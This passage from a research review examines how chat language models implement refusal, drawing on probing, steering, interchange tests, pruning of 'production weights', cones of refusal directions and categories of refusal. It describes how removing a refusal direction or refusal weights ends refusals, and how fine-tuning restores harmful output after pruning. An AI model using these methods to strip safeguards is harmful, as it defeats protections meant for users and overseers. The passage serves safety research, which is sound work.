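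The scores were very high even for the untrained network, which cannot have recognised anything, because the directions were picking up differences in wording. When the researchers rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, early scores in some categories fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, although violence and privacy stayed near the top. The untrained network scored near chance, and later checkpoints improved roughly steadily, only when the harmless prompts kept the structure of the harmful ones. A model does seem to learn about harm during pretraining, but an ordinary probe makes this appear to happen much earlier than it does.

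The harmfulness directions also changed more at supervised fine-tuning than at any other transition between stages, and then remained stable, much like the moral subspace. The large shift in the refusal direction therefore happened while post-training was also reorganising related representations.

Steering gives the most useful result for the gate hypothesis. The researchers took harm directions from later checkpoints and added them to the finished chat model, which normally refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. Steering towards harm raised refusals sharply, in some cases to nearly all prompts, while steering away from it lowered them only modestly. If refusal depended on this signal alone, steering away from harm should have nearly ended it. This suggests that refusal has other inputs, or that the direction captures only part of what the model represents about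 harm. Directions from late pretraining changed refusals modestly in the expected way, so the chat model's refusal mechanism responds to something that was present before post-training.

### A narrow channel before the reply

Reblitz-Richardson studied what refusal depends on at the decision token, a template token just before the reply. The figure of 8 to 15 effective dimensions at this token is a participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the activations along their principal axes, the ratio is

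$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Four axes with equal variance give a ratio of 4. Four axes with variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 169/103, or about 1.6, because one axis accounts for most of the variation. OLMo-3's ratio is 14.7 at the decision token and more than 40 at the words of the request.

This narrowness undermines a common test of whether two things are related, measuring how much one direction overlaps with a subspace. In a space with 14.7 effective dimensions, a random direction has an expected overlap of about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, with any three-dimensional subspace. Reblitz-Richardson held out one moral direction at a time, measured its overlap with the others at the decision token, and found values between 0.40 and 0.47, about what a random direction would give. Since even a moral direction fails the test at this token, a refusal direction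 that fails it there could still carry moral content.

Directly comparing two directions at the same token avoids that problem. Reblitz-Richardson derived a moral-judgement direction from the difference between activations just before approving and disapproving judgements. Its cosine with the refusal direction is 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama-3.1 and 0.32 in Qwen2.5. In so few dimensions, random directions can reach 0.4 to 0.5, so none of these values indicates a connection. A separate gate would produce values like these, but so could two causally linked signals.

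### What the refusal signal depends on

To look for a causal link, Reblitz-Richardson ran an interchange test on OLMo-3 with 42 pairs of requests. The two requests in a pair have similar wording but opposite moral status, such as asking how to embezzle an employer's funds and asking how to manage them honestly. Copying activations from one request's run into the other's moved the model's state at the decision token along both the refusal direction and the moral-judgement direction. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activations that lay along the main 1, 3, 8 or 16 moral directions, and calculated how much of the full effect remained:

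| Moral directions copied | Share of effect on refusal | Share of effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

Copying more moral directions keeps increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stops growing after three. Even with all 16 copied, about 76% of the influence on refusal comes from outside them. A single harm direction accounts for 33% of the effect on refusal, more than the 16 moral directions together. This is possible because part of the harm direction lies outside the moral subspace. Copying random directions has almost no effect.

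Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a perception of harm and makes almost no use of the model's wider moral knowledge. The table supports the claim about moral knowledge well, but the claim about harm needs a qualification. If one harm direction accounts for a third of the effect, roughly two thirds comes from something else. That could be information about harm that a single direction misses, or it could be topic or wording, since even closely matched requests differ in both.

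The sample is also small, at 42 pairs, of which 23 came from a first run and 19 from a replication that was inconclusive on its own. The interval around the 24% figure runs from 13 to 41%, which excludes the 66% for judgement. But when the difference in how much judgement and refusal depend on the moral subspace is estimated directly, the interval includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be needed to determine whether they differ. The test also measured internal signals rather than replies, partly because OLMo-3 rarely refuses on the basis of intent. On a graded series of requests, it refused only about 17% of those with the worst intent.

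In a further experiment on OLMo-3, which did measure replies, Reblitz-Richardson removed one direction at a time at layer 16 and gave the model 100 harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction changed the outcome for half of them. The model refused 33 that it had answered before and answered 17 that it had refused. Its accuracy on moral questions was 75.0%, compared with 74.2% before. Removing random directions changed no outcomes. This result comes close to meeting the separation test, because refusal changed a great deal while moral judgement hardly changed.

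It is less clear whether moral judgement influences refusal. Removing the moral-judgement direction turned 12 answers into refusals and no refusals into answers. Moral judgement may therefore influence refusal, as it would if the model recognised harm first and the gate acted on that recognition. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open the alternative that the removed direction lies close to the gate.

### The exception in Llama

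Reblitz-Richardson ran the full causal test only on OLMo-3. Smaller checks on the other three models gave conflicting results. Refusal in GPT-OSS-20B appears to depend on harm, but the evidence is only a correlation between directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, a swap experiment with 19 pairs suggested that refusal depends on more than a single harm signal, but did not show how much more.

Llama-3.1 8B gave the opposite result to OLMo-3. At layer 12, copying only the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so refusal in this model depends on moral content about as broadly as judgement does. The harm direction alone reproduced 59%. In OLMo-3, copying the moral directions at the same layer reproduced 43% of the effect on refusal and 53% of the effect on judgement. The gap between refusal and judgement is small in both models at this depth, so they differ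 mainly in how much of the refusal signal comes from moral content.

Removing the refusal direction from the weights also affects the models differently. In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, it ended refusals on a set of harmful requests, and accuracy on 48 moral scenarios stayed within the range that random removals produce. In Llama-3.1, refusals fell only from 90% to 47.5%, while accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. Random removals of the same size left accuracy at about 75%. At half strength, the removal lowered accuracy by 8 points while the model still refused 90% of the requests, so answering more requests did not cause the drop in accuracy.

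With this direction, Llama-3.1 fails the test of separation from recognition, if moral judgement is a fair proxy for recognising harmful requests. The two are different abilities, and a model could get worse at judging moral scenarios and still identify a request for a bomb as dangerous. A better-chosen direction might also do less damage, since Wollschläger and colleagues reduced the loss of truthfulness by optimising the direction instead of averaging, but nobody has yet shown this for moral judgement in Llama. Llama's refusal and judgement directions have a cosine of 0.08, the lowest of the three models compared, yet removing refusal damages judgement most in Llama. The angle between two directions is therefore a poor guide to whether one can change without the other.

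## Refusing and producing the content

Arditi and colleagues' ablations show that a model can lose refusal and keep its ability to answer. Testing whether refusal is separate from the production of harmful content also requires the opposite intervention, one that damages harmful answers and leaves refusal working. Orgad and colleagues did this by deleting individual weights from three chat models, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

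### Finding the weights

Orgad and colleagues began by disabling refusal in each model and collecting its answers to 412 harmful requests. They then estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers. The estimate uses the loss, which is high when the model finds an answer improbable:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}), \qquad I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right]$$

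The score *I* is the weight's value times the gradient of the loss, averaged over the answers. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting a weight *W* to zero changes the weight by −*W*, so the loss changes by roughly −*I*. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. Deleting the weights with the most negative scores should therefore reduce the likelihood of harmful answers the most.

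Many of these weights also help the model write grammatical sentences or recall facts. To spare them, Orgad and colleagues scored every weight again on 412 answers to everyday requests, this time ignoring the sign. They deleted only the weights that ranked high for harmful answers and not for benign ones:

$$S(p,q) = S_{\text{harmful}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{benign}}(p)$$

Here *S*(*q*) is the top fraction *q* of weights on each ranking. In Llama, the candidates were the top 0.004% for harmful answers, excluding any also in the top 0.07% for benign ones. Across the three models, the deleted weights (the "production weights") made up about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the total. In a model with eight billion weights, 0.001% is 80,000 weights.

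The formula treats each deletion separately and does not account for how weights interact, so it only identifies candidates. The evidence comes from how the pruned models behave.

### What the pruned models lose

Orgad and colleagues scored replies with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives 0 to a refusal and 1 to a fully compliant, specific answer. A reply that complies but contains nothing useful also scores low.

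They also disabled refusal in the pruned models, so that a refusal would not be mistaken for a lost ability to answer. On the validation requests, pruning could still cut the harmfulness score by 97% in Llama and Qwen2.5-14B and by 92% in Qwen2.5-32B, while lowering accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions, by at most 0.10. The effect was smaller on requests from a different test set, where Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 and the pruned Qwen2.5-32B still scored 0.46. Pruning clearly weakens the models' ability to produce harmful content, but two of the three keep much of it.

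General ability declined much less. In the main experiments, TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.64 in Llama and from 0.69 to 0.65 in Qwen2.5-14B. The largest losses were in following instructions.

Three controls make it unlikely that deleting any small set of weights would have had the same effect. Deleting random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network changed almost nothing. Deleting the next-ranked weights reduced harmful answers, but by less, so the production weights are the most important part of a larger set with no sharp boundary. Orgad and colleagues also used the same method to look for weights that support factual recall. When they deleted those weights, both trivia answers and harmful answers got worse, so the method does not isolate every ability it is applied to. Factual recall is a broad ability, though, so a narrow harmless one, such as writing recipes,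 would be a closer comparison.

The effect also extends across kinds of harm. Deleting weights identified only from answers about malware, with any overlapping requests removed, sharply reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, used these shared weights to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour behaves badly in general. The later version separates emergent misalignment from harmful content production, reporting that deleting the production weights reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, while deleting weights found from the narrow training data reduced it consistently.

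When the pruned models cannot refuse, their output is often incoherent. In the published examples, Qwen2.5-14B repeats the letter "I", and Llama loops through a garbled statement about not providing the information. These outputs may be remnants of refusals, which commonly begin with "I". If so, part of the drop in harmfulness comes from refusals that the models keep starting but cannot finish, and the models have lost less of their ability to produce harmful content than the scores suggest.

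The underlying knowledge mostly survives pruning. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on a small set of harmful examples, the models regained much of their ability to produce harmful content, but some replies had the layout and vocabulary of a harmful answer without any usable content. StrongREJECT tended to overrate these replies, so the researchers added a second judge that scored how useful each reply would be to someone with bad intentions. Fine-tuned models that had not been pruned had a median score of 9 out of 10, while the pruned ones got many more scores between 1 and 4. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) suggests something similar about a different edit, which seems to bypass the harmful capability without removing it.

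### A lesion for each ability

Orgad and colleagues also deleted weights that support refusal, using two methods of different strength. The table gives the results of both as a range. They measured harmfulness in the unaltered models and those without production weights under conditions that discouraged refusal but did not rule it out.

| Model | Weights deleted | Harmful requests refused | Harmfulness score |
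|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | None | 85% | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Production | 99% | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Refusal | 6–11% | 0.73–0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Production | 100% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Refusal | 4–19% | 0.64–0.78 |

This is a double dissociation, but a model cannot both refuse and answer, so shifting a single balance between the two in opposite directions could also produce these figures. The test with refusal disabled is better evidence, because Llama's score still fell by about half. A shift towards refusal cannot easily explain that drop unless refusal was only partly disabled.

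The two sets of weights hardly overlap. Orgad and colleagues compared the sets of weights for production, refusal, explaining harm and detecting harm using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights two sets share by the number that appear in either. Every pair scored below 0.033. Two sets of 1,000 weights with 60 in common would score 0.031.

Low overlap between two sets of weights is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it looks, because sets with few weights in common can evidently disrupt the same behaviour. In Llama, the two methods of finding refusal weights both ended most refusals, yet the sets they picked overlapped by only 0.02%. One set was about 2,600 times as large as the other, which alone would keep that figure low.

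Harmful answers need the production weights, but they also need the grammar, facts and reasoning that the model uses for everything else. When Orgad and colleagues kept only the production weights and set the rest to zero, the model collapsed.

### A narrow band and a broad one

Orgad and colleagues' definition of a gate requires a narrow band of layers, so they searched for one by halving. They deleted the refusal weights in one half of the layers, then in the other, kept whichever half gave the same result as deleting them in every layer, and divided it again. When neither half alone gave that result, they trimmed the remaining band one layer at a time from each end.

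If neither half of the model had worked at the start, they would have slid a window half the model's length across every position, in case the mechanism spanned the middle. They did have to do this for the production weights.

| Model | Layers | Smallest band that ends refusal | Smallest band that impairs production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | 5 (16%) | 16 (50%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 6 (12%) | None up to half the model |
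| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 7 (11%) | None up to half the model |

In Llama, deleting the production weights in one window of 16 layers lowered the score about as much as deleting all of them (0.32 against 0.35). Deleting them in any eight-layer window within those 16 left the score at 0.61 or higher, close to the unpruned model's 0.67. Orgad and colleagues conclude that refusal passes through a narrow band of layers, while harmful production is spread widely. They add that this wide spread counts against a natural reading of their main result, that pruning cuts a single step on the path to a harmful answer, because a single step would have shown up in a short band.

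The contrast is probably real, but the comparison was uneven. Orgad and colleagues ran this search with the larger of their two sets of refusal weights, although they had roughly matched the smaller set in size to the production weights. If the larger set is spread evenly over the layers, five layers of Llama contain about 400 times as many refusal weights as the whole model has production weights. Deleting that many weights is much more likely to succeed within a few layers. Repeating the search with sets of equal size would show how much of the difference remains.

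### Damage to recognition

The lesions also affected what the models could recognise. Orgad and colleagues showed the models harmful requests and harmless counterparts, asked whether each was harmful, and asked them to explain why the harmful ones were. A judge model scored the explanations out of 5.

| Model | Weights deleted | Harmful requests called harmful | Harmless requests called harmful | Explanation |
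|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | None | 99% | 2% | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Production | 100% | 32% | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Refusal | 99% | 39–63% | 3.0–3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 99% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Production | 90% | 8% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Refusal | 18–63% | 0–12% | 2.4–3.7 |

Without their refusal weights, Llama called many harmless requests harmful, and Qwen missed many harmful ones. The models' explanations also got worse. After the larger deletion, Qwen wrote coherently but gave absurd reasons. It objected to a request about pirating software because "pirate software" is an ambiguous phrase, and to one about a cyberattack because such attacks are expensive. After the smaller deletion, the models tended to carry out the harmful request when Orgad and colleagues asked only for an explanation.

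Neither deletion therefore isolates a mechanism separate from recognition. The weights that Orgad and colleagues deleted probably include some that recognition uses, along with any that belong to a gate. A more selective intervention is possible in at least some models, since Reblitz-Richardson removed a single direction from OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 and left moral judgement almost unchanged.

Deleting the production weights did less damage to recognition, but the researchers had to bypass refusal to see this, because the pruned models refused even to discuss harmful requests. Qwen's refusal rate rose from 1% to 99% on requests for an explanation and from 0% to 91% on yes-or-no questions. When refusal was bypassed, the answers were still mostly right. Orgad and colleagues take this as evidence that refusal is a gate in front of abilities that remain intact, and that the model defaults to refusing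 when something else is damaged.

They also tried to delete detection by itself. In Llama they could not, because detection, trivia accuracy and coherence all declined together as they deleted more weights. In Qwen they appeared to succeed, and the resulting model called almost no harmful requests harmful but still refused 81% of them. But it also answered "no" to every harmless request, so it may have lost the tendency to say "yes" rather than the ability to recognise harm. Its average score on a set of reasoning tests, some of which consist of yes-or-no questions, fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

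Under conditions that discouraged refusal, deleting the weights Qwen uses to explain harm raised its harmfulness score from 0.17 to 0.51. Some of these weights therefore seem to help it refuse, which hints at how recognizing harm contributes to refusal.

### Why damaged production brings more refusals

If refusal is a separable gate, damaging a model's ability to answer should not affect whether it refuses, so the model should attempt the same requests as before and answer them badly. Orgad and colleagues found that the pruned models refused more often, even when asked harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to topics such as insider trading that models learn to refuse.

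| Model | Long answers | Refusals | Apologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 86.4% → 12.1% | 2.3% → 70.1% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.7% → 93.3% | 0% → 1.4% | 0% → 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8% → 89.7% | 0% → 0.5% | 0% → 45.9% |

Llama mostly stopped answering. The Qwen models apologised and then generally answered anyway, so a model can produce the words of a refusal without withholding the content. A learned habit of opening with an apology and continuing with text that fits it would not explain the Qwen replies.

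Orgad and colleagues suggest that refusal increases after pruning because some of the deleted weights normally suppress it. This is plausible, since their method selects any weight that makes a harmful answer more likely, whether it supplies the content or prevents a refusal. Across models and pruning strengths, larger reductions in harmfulness went with larger increases in refusal (a correlation of 0.66) when the models were still able to refuse.

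A competition between refusing and answering would produce the same result without any such weights. Pruning weakens the answers, so refusal should then win on mildly suspicious requests, as in the toy example. Harmless questions about money are requests of this kind. The increase in refusals is therefore some of the best evidence so far for a competition.

This evidence isn't decisive, because pruning also changed which requests the models classified as harmful. Llama classified 32% of harmless requests as harmful after pruning, up from 2%, and an ordinary gate would refuse more harmless requests if the harm detector feeding it flagged more of them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to restore the original harm signal in the pruned model and see whether it still refused the financial questions.

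### How the separation develops in training

The weights that produce harmful content are easier to isolate in chat models than in base models. Orgad and colleagues pruned models at many strengths and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness for a given loss of TriviaQA accuracy. When the models could still refuse, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92% in the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B and 48% in its base version, with accuracy falling by at most 0.05. Separation also improves with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, they could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, could do so with a noticeable loss of ability at 7 billion, and did best at 14 and 32 billion.

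The published checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B show when the change happens. These are the results with refusal disabled:

| Checkpoint | Harmfulness before pruning | Reduction for a loss of up to 0.05 | Reduction for a loss of up to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.64 | 83.1% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 72.8% | 95.6% |

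All three checkpoints produce about equally harmful answers before pruning. They differ in how far pruning can remove those answers without ruining the model's other abilities. Allowing accuracy to fall by 0.10 is fairly generous, since the fine-tuned checkpoint's accuracy is only 0.43 before pruning, but the jump after fine-tuning is just as clear with a limit of 0.05.

When the fine-tuned checkpoint could still refuse, pruning reduced its harmful answers by 82%. Most of that reduction came from the refusal rate rising from 46% to 96% of replies, and disabling refusal removed much of the benefit. Orgad and colleagues infer that separation develops in two steps. In their account, training first installs a refusal gate, which pruning can strengthen. Later training, possibly the preference optimisation, then concentrates the components that harmful answers depend on into a small set of weights,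 which they call mechanistic compression.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) independently supports the first step, using a smaller and older model, OLMo-2 1B. Removing the refusal direction had almost no effect on the base model, which hardly refused anyway. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of 60 harmful requests, and removing the direction reduced its refusals. The effect was much larger after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, although the direction had barely changed. A refusal signal is therefore present after fine-tuning, and the model relies on it more after later training.

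The second step is harder to attribute to training in refusal, because fine-tuning already included safety examples and most of the preference stage concerns other things. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 10,957 examples from CoCoNot, a collection of safety prompts, in OLMo-3's fine-tuning data and 2,203 in its preference data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the preference pairs contrast an answer from a large Qwen3 model with one from a very small Qwen3 model, another 125,000 are pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 are longer conversations. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference tuning for the model's reasoning version mainly as a way to improve capabilities.

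The preference stage did not make the model safer on ordinary requests, either. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the same series of checkpoints on two sets of harmful prompts. The fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of one set and 4.8% of the other. Preference optimisation raised both rates, and the final model's rates were 3.9% and 9.8%. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) also found that training on OLMo-3's preference data left a model easier to jailbreak than the fine-tuned model it started from. However, in Orgad and colleagues' conditions that discouraged refusal, the preference-tuned checkpoint refused 79% of harmful requests and the fine-tuned one 46%. Which checkpoint refuses best depends on the test, but the ability to isolate production clearly doesn't simply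 follow the refusal rate.

Safety training may still be necessary. Mistral-7B-Instruct learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, and with refusal disabled its best reduction for a loss of 0.10 was 39.7%, about the same as the fine-tuned OLMo-3. But Mistral differs from the other models in many other ways. Contrasting strong answers with weak ones might also be enough to make many specialised abilities easier to isolate, whether or not they are harmful. Orgad and colleagues say that a more controlled experiment is needed to find out whether preference optimisation drives the change. The obvious one would be to train the same fine-tuned model twice, once with the safety pairs in its preference data and once without, and prune both versions.

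## One refusal mechanism or several

Most experiments so far have used harmful requests. Chat models also decline requests because they lack the information, the request is too vague, or it asks for something only a person could do. For refusal to be a single mechanism, it would have to depend on the same signal in all these cases.

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) raised early doubts about a single refusal signal, concluding in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* that refusal is nonlinear and multidimensional. They plotted activations from six chat models with at most 3.2 billion parameters. Nonlinear methods separated harmful from harmless prompts more cleanly than a linear method did, and some plots showed sub-clusters. But they did not intervene on the models, and they sorted the prompts by harmfulness, not by whether the model refused, so the sub-clusters may only reflect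 different topics.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues tested the question by intervening. They extended their gradient-descent search from single directions to sets of directions, all at right angles to each other, whose mixtures also control refusal when removed or added. If the directions are **b**₁ to **b**ₙ and the weights λ cannot be negative, the mixtures form a cone:

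$$\mathcal{R}_n = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{\mathbf{0}\}$$

All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models tested had cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions. Among 256 directions drawn at random from each cone, the least effective became weaker as the number of dimensions grew. In the Qwen2.5 family they weakened more slowly in larger models, possibly because the residual streams of those models have more room (5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest). In Gemma 2 2B, different directions from one cone seemed to work on different requests, so they are probably not interchangeable.

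A single refusal signal can produce a cone. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 7, and a harmful prompt has the activation (10, 0). The directions **p** = (0.8, 0.6) and **q** = (0.6, −0.8) are at right angles. Removing **p** leaves (3.6, −4.8), and removing **q** leaves (6.4, 4.8). The first number is below 7 in both cases, so the model answers. Removing any direction between **p** and **q** also works. The cones therefore show that researchers can influence refusal along many directions, but they don't show how many mechanisms produce it.

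### Why a right angle is not enough

Two perpendicular refusal directions can still depend on each other. Removing one leaves the activation's component along the other unchanged within that layer, but later layers can connect the two. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the averaged one (the kind that Arditi and colleagues used). When they removed either direction, the other became weaker in later layers.

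They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions **λ** and **μ** are independent if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer *l* examined:

$$\cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}, \boldsymbol{\lambda}\big) = \cos\big(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}^{(l)}_{-\boldsymbol{\mu}}, \boldsymbol{\lambda}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}, \boldsymbol{\mu}\big) = \cos\big(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}^{(l)}_{-\boldsymbol{\lambda}}, \boldsymbol{\mu}\big)$$

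Here **x** is the normal activation, and the tilde marks a run with the direction in the subscript removed.

For example, suppose each activation has three numbers, **λ** points along the first, **μ** points along the second, and a later layer adds the first number to the second.

| Run | Earlier layer | Later layer | Cosine with **μ** at the later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (4, 1, 10) | (4, 5, 10) | 0.42 |
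| **λ** removed | (0, 1, 10) | (0, 1, 10) | 0.10 |

Removing λ leaves the second number at 1 at the earlier layer. The number is also 1 at the later layer, instead of 5, because that layer added nothing to it. So the two directions are not independent, even though they are perpendicular.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for refusal directions that were independent of the averaged direction and of each other. The independence is approximate, because they penalised changes in the cosines without ruling them out. They found several directions. Each tended to end fewer refusals than the one before, but all did far better than random directions. The weakening could mean that a model has only a few independent directions, or that the search gets harder with every added constraint.

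The effects were also roughly additive. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of the independent directions at once prevented more refusals. Removing four prevented more than removing the averaged direction did, but removing further directions added little. Removing averaged directions from several layers at once produced no such gain.

Additive effects don't require several gates, because several inputs to one gate would also add up. The stronger evidence against a single gate is that these directions are independent of the averaged one. If the averaged direction carries the gate's signal, removing an independent direction would leave that signal almost unchanged and should not end refusals. Either refusal has a second route, or the routes meet in a signal that the averaged direction misses. They could also meet in the last 10% of layers, where Wollschläger and colleagues did not enforce independence.

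Wollschläger and colleagues found all the directions by optimising towards the same example replies, which they had generated by adding or removing the averaged direction. They acknowledge that these shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also tested the independent directions only on harmful requests, so it isn't known whether any of them is involved in other kinds of refusal.

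### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues collected 11 sets of prompts, grouped by the reason a model might refuse them. Six concern safety, content policy or professional advice, two concern abilities the model lacks, two contain incomplete or unanswerable requests, and one contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each set, they computed an average-difference direction in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

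In Gemma, refusal directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. These values are weak evidence about shared mechanisms, because Joad and colleagues measured them just before the reply, where Reblitz-Richardson found so few effective dimensions that random directions can reach cosines of 0.4 to 0.5. The differences between categories are still real, since directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95.

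Joad and colleagues then steered each model along each direction, using 200 prompts chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. These are some of the results for Gemma, with the reason that its refusals most often gave:

| Direction | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Usual reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as human | 100% | 97% | Lack of ability (100%) |
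| Incomplete request | 92% | 94% | Unclear request (76%) |
| Help with crime | 100% | 100% | Safety or ethics (88%) |
| Professional advice | 100% | 100% | Safety or ethics (100%) |

Steering along any of the directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the incomplete-request direction replied that it couldn't understand the question, while one steered along the direction for treating the model as human said it was an AI and not capable of stealing.

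The similar trade-off is weaker evidence for a shared control than it seems, because at these strengths the model refuses almost everything and the directions have little room to differ. Weaker steering is more informative. At lower strengths, the directions for lack of ability and unclear requests acted slightly more gradually but followed the same overall pattern. In one exception, steering Qwen-7B along the incomplete-request direction left both refusal rates at their starting level of about 50%. The link between direction and stated reason was also weaker outside Gemma. In Llama, for example, steering along the direction for treating the model as human most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

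#### Removing the directions

Joad and colleagues also removed each direction and counted how many refusals on a common set of prompts disappeared. They compared these counts with the count for a mixed direction, computed from prompts of all 11 kinds.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Help with crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
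| Incomplete request | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A shared component would explain why one mixed direction works so much better than the directions that went into it. If each category's direction is an equal mix of a shared component and a component of its own, any two directions have a cosine of 0.5. Removing one category's direction would then remove all of the shared signal on that category's prompts, but only half of it on the others. The separate components largely cancel out in the average of all 11 directions, so removing that average would remove the shared signal on every category's prompts.

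In another test, removing the general safety direction ended most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities. That range is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% figure for the same direction in Gemma, unless the two tests used very different prompts. Both tests suggest that a safety direction alone does not capture everything refusal depends on.

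#### A shared core of features

Sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama gave similar results. For each category, Joad and colleagues picked the ten latents that best distinguished refused from answered prompts. A small number of latents recurred across the categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few and matched particular styles, such as legal disclaimers. Steering with a category's latents increased refusals of all kinds, and steering with random latents had much weaker effects.

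It is less clear what the core represents. Automatic labelling described some latents as harm-related in one dataset and capability-related in another. Joad and colleagues also measured the latents at the token just before the reply, where the model is about to write something like "I'm sorry" whatever the reason for refusing. Some of the core could therefore represent this shared opening rather than a shared decision to refuse.

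### Lack of knowledge and ambiguity

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these two kinds of refusal more closely. They built 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and format. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unsupported, another asks about something real but sensitive, and the other two are answerable versions of these. For example, each prompt might ask for the phone number of a different person or organisation. The researchers used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a version of each that they had trained further to refuse.

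The directions for lack of knowledge and for safety had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. This layer was a quarter to half of the way through the network, far from the output, so shared refusal words are unlikely to explain the similarity. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line midway between them. This adds no information, because the projection follows from the angle between the directions, and two perpendicular directions would each have a projection of 0.71.

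A probe trained to detect safety refusals also detected refusals for lack of knowledge with 80 to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on refusals for lack of knowledge detected safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. At the final layer of the Llama version trained further, the shared direction promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words about what is currently available. Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The evidence is stronger for the shared component than for the order, because activations usually grow with depth and they did not correct for that growth when they located the components specific to each kind of refusal.

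Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found much less in common between ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful requests, which they compared mainly in Qwen3-4B. Their paired prompts differed only in the part that should make the model hold back. One pair asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that identifies the version. The most effective directions for the three kinds had pairwise cosines of only 0.09 to 0.19.

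The steering results were also uneven. Changing the ambiguity direction affected how often the model held back on fictional subjects but did not affect its responses to harmful requests. Changing the harm direction affected its responses to both ambiguous requests and fictional subjects. In one case, subtracting the harm direction led the model to invent an actress for a fictional role it had previously said it didn't recognise.

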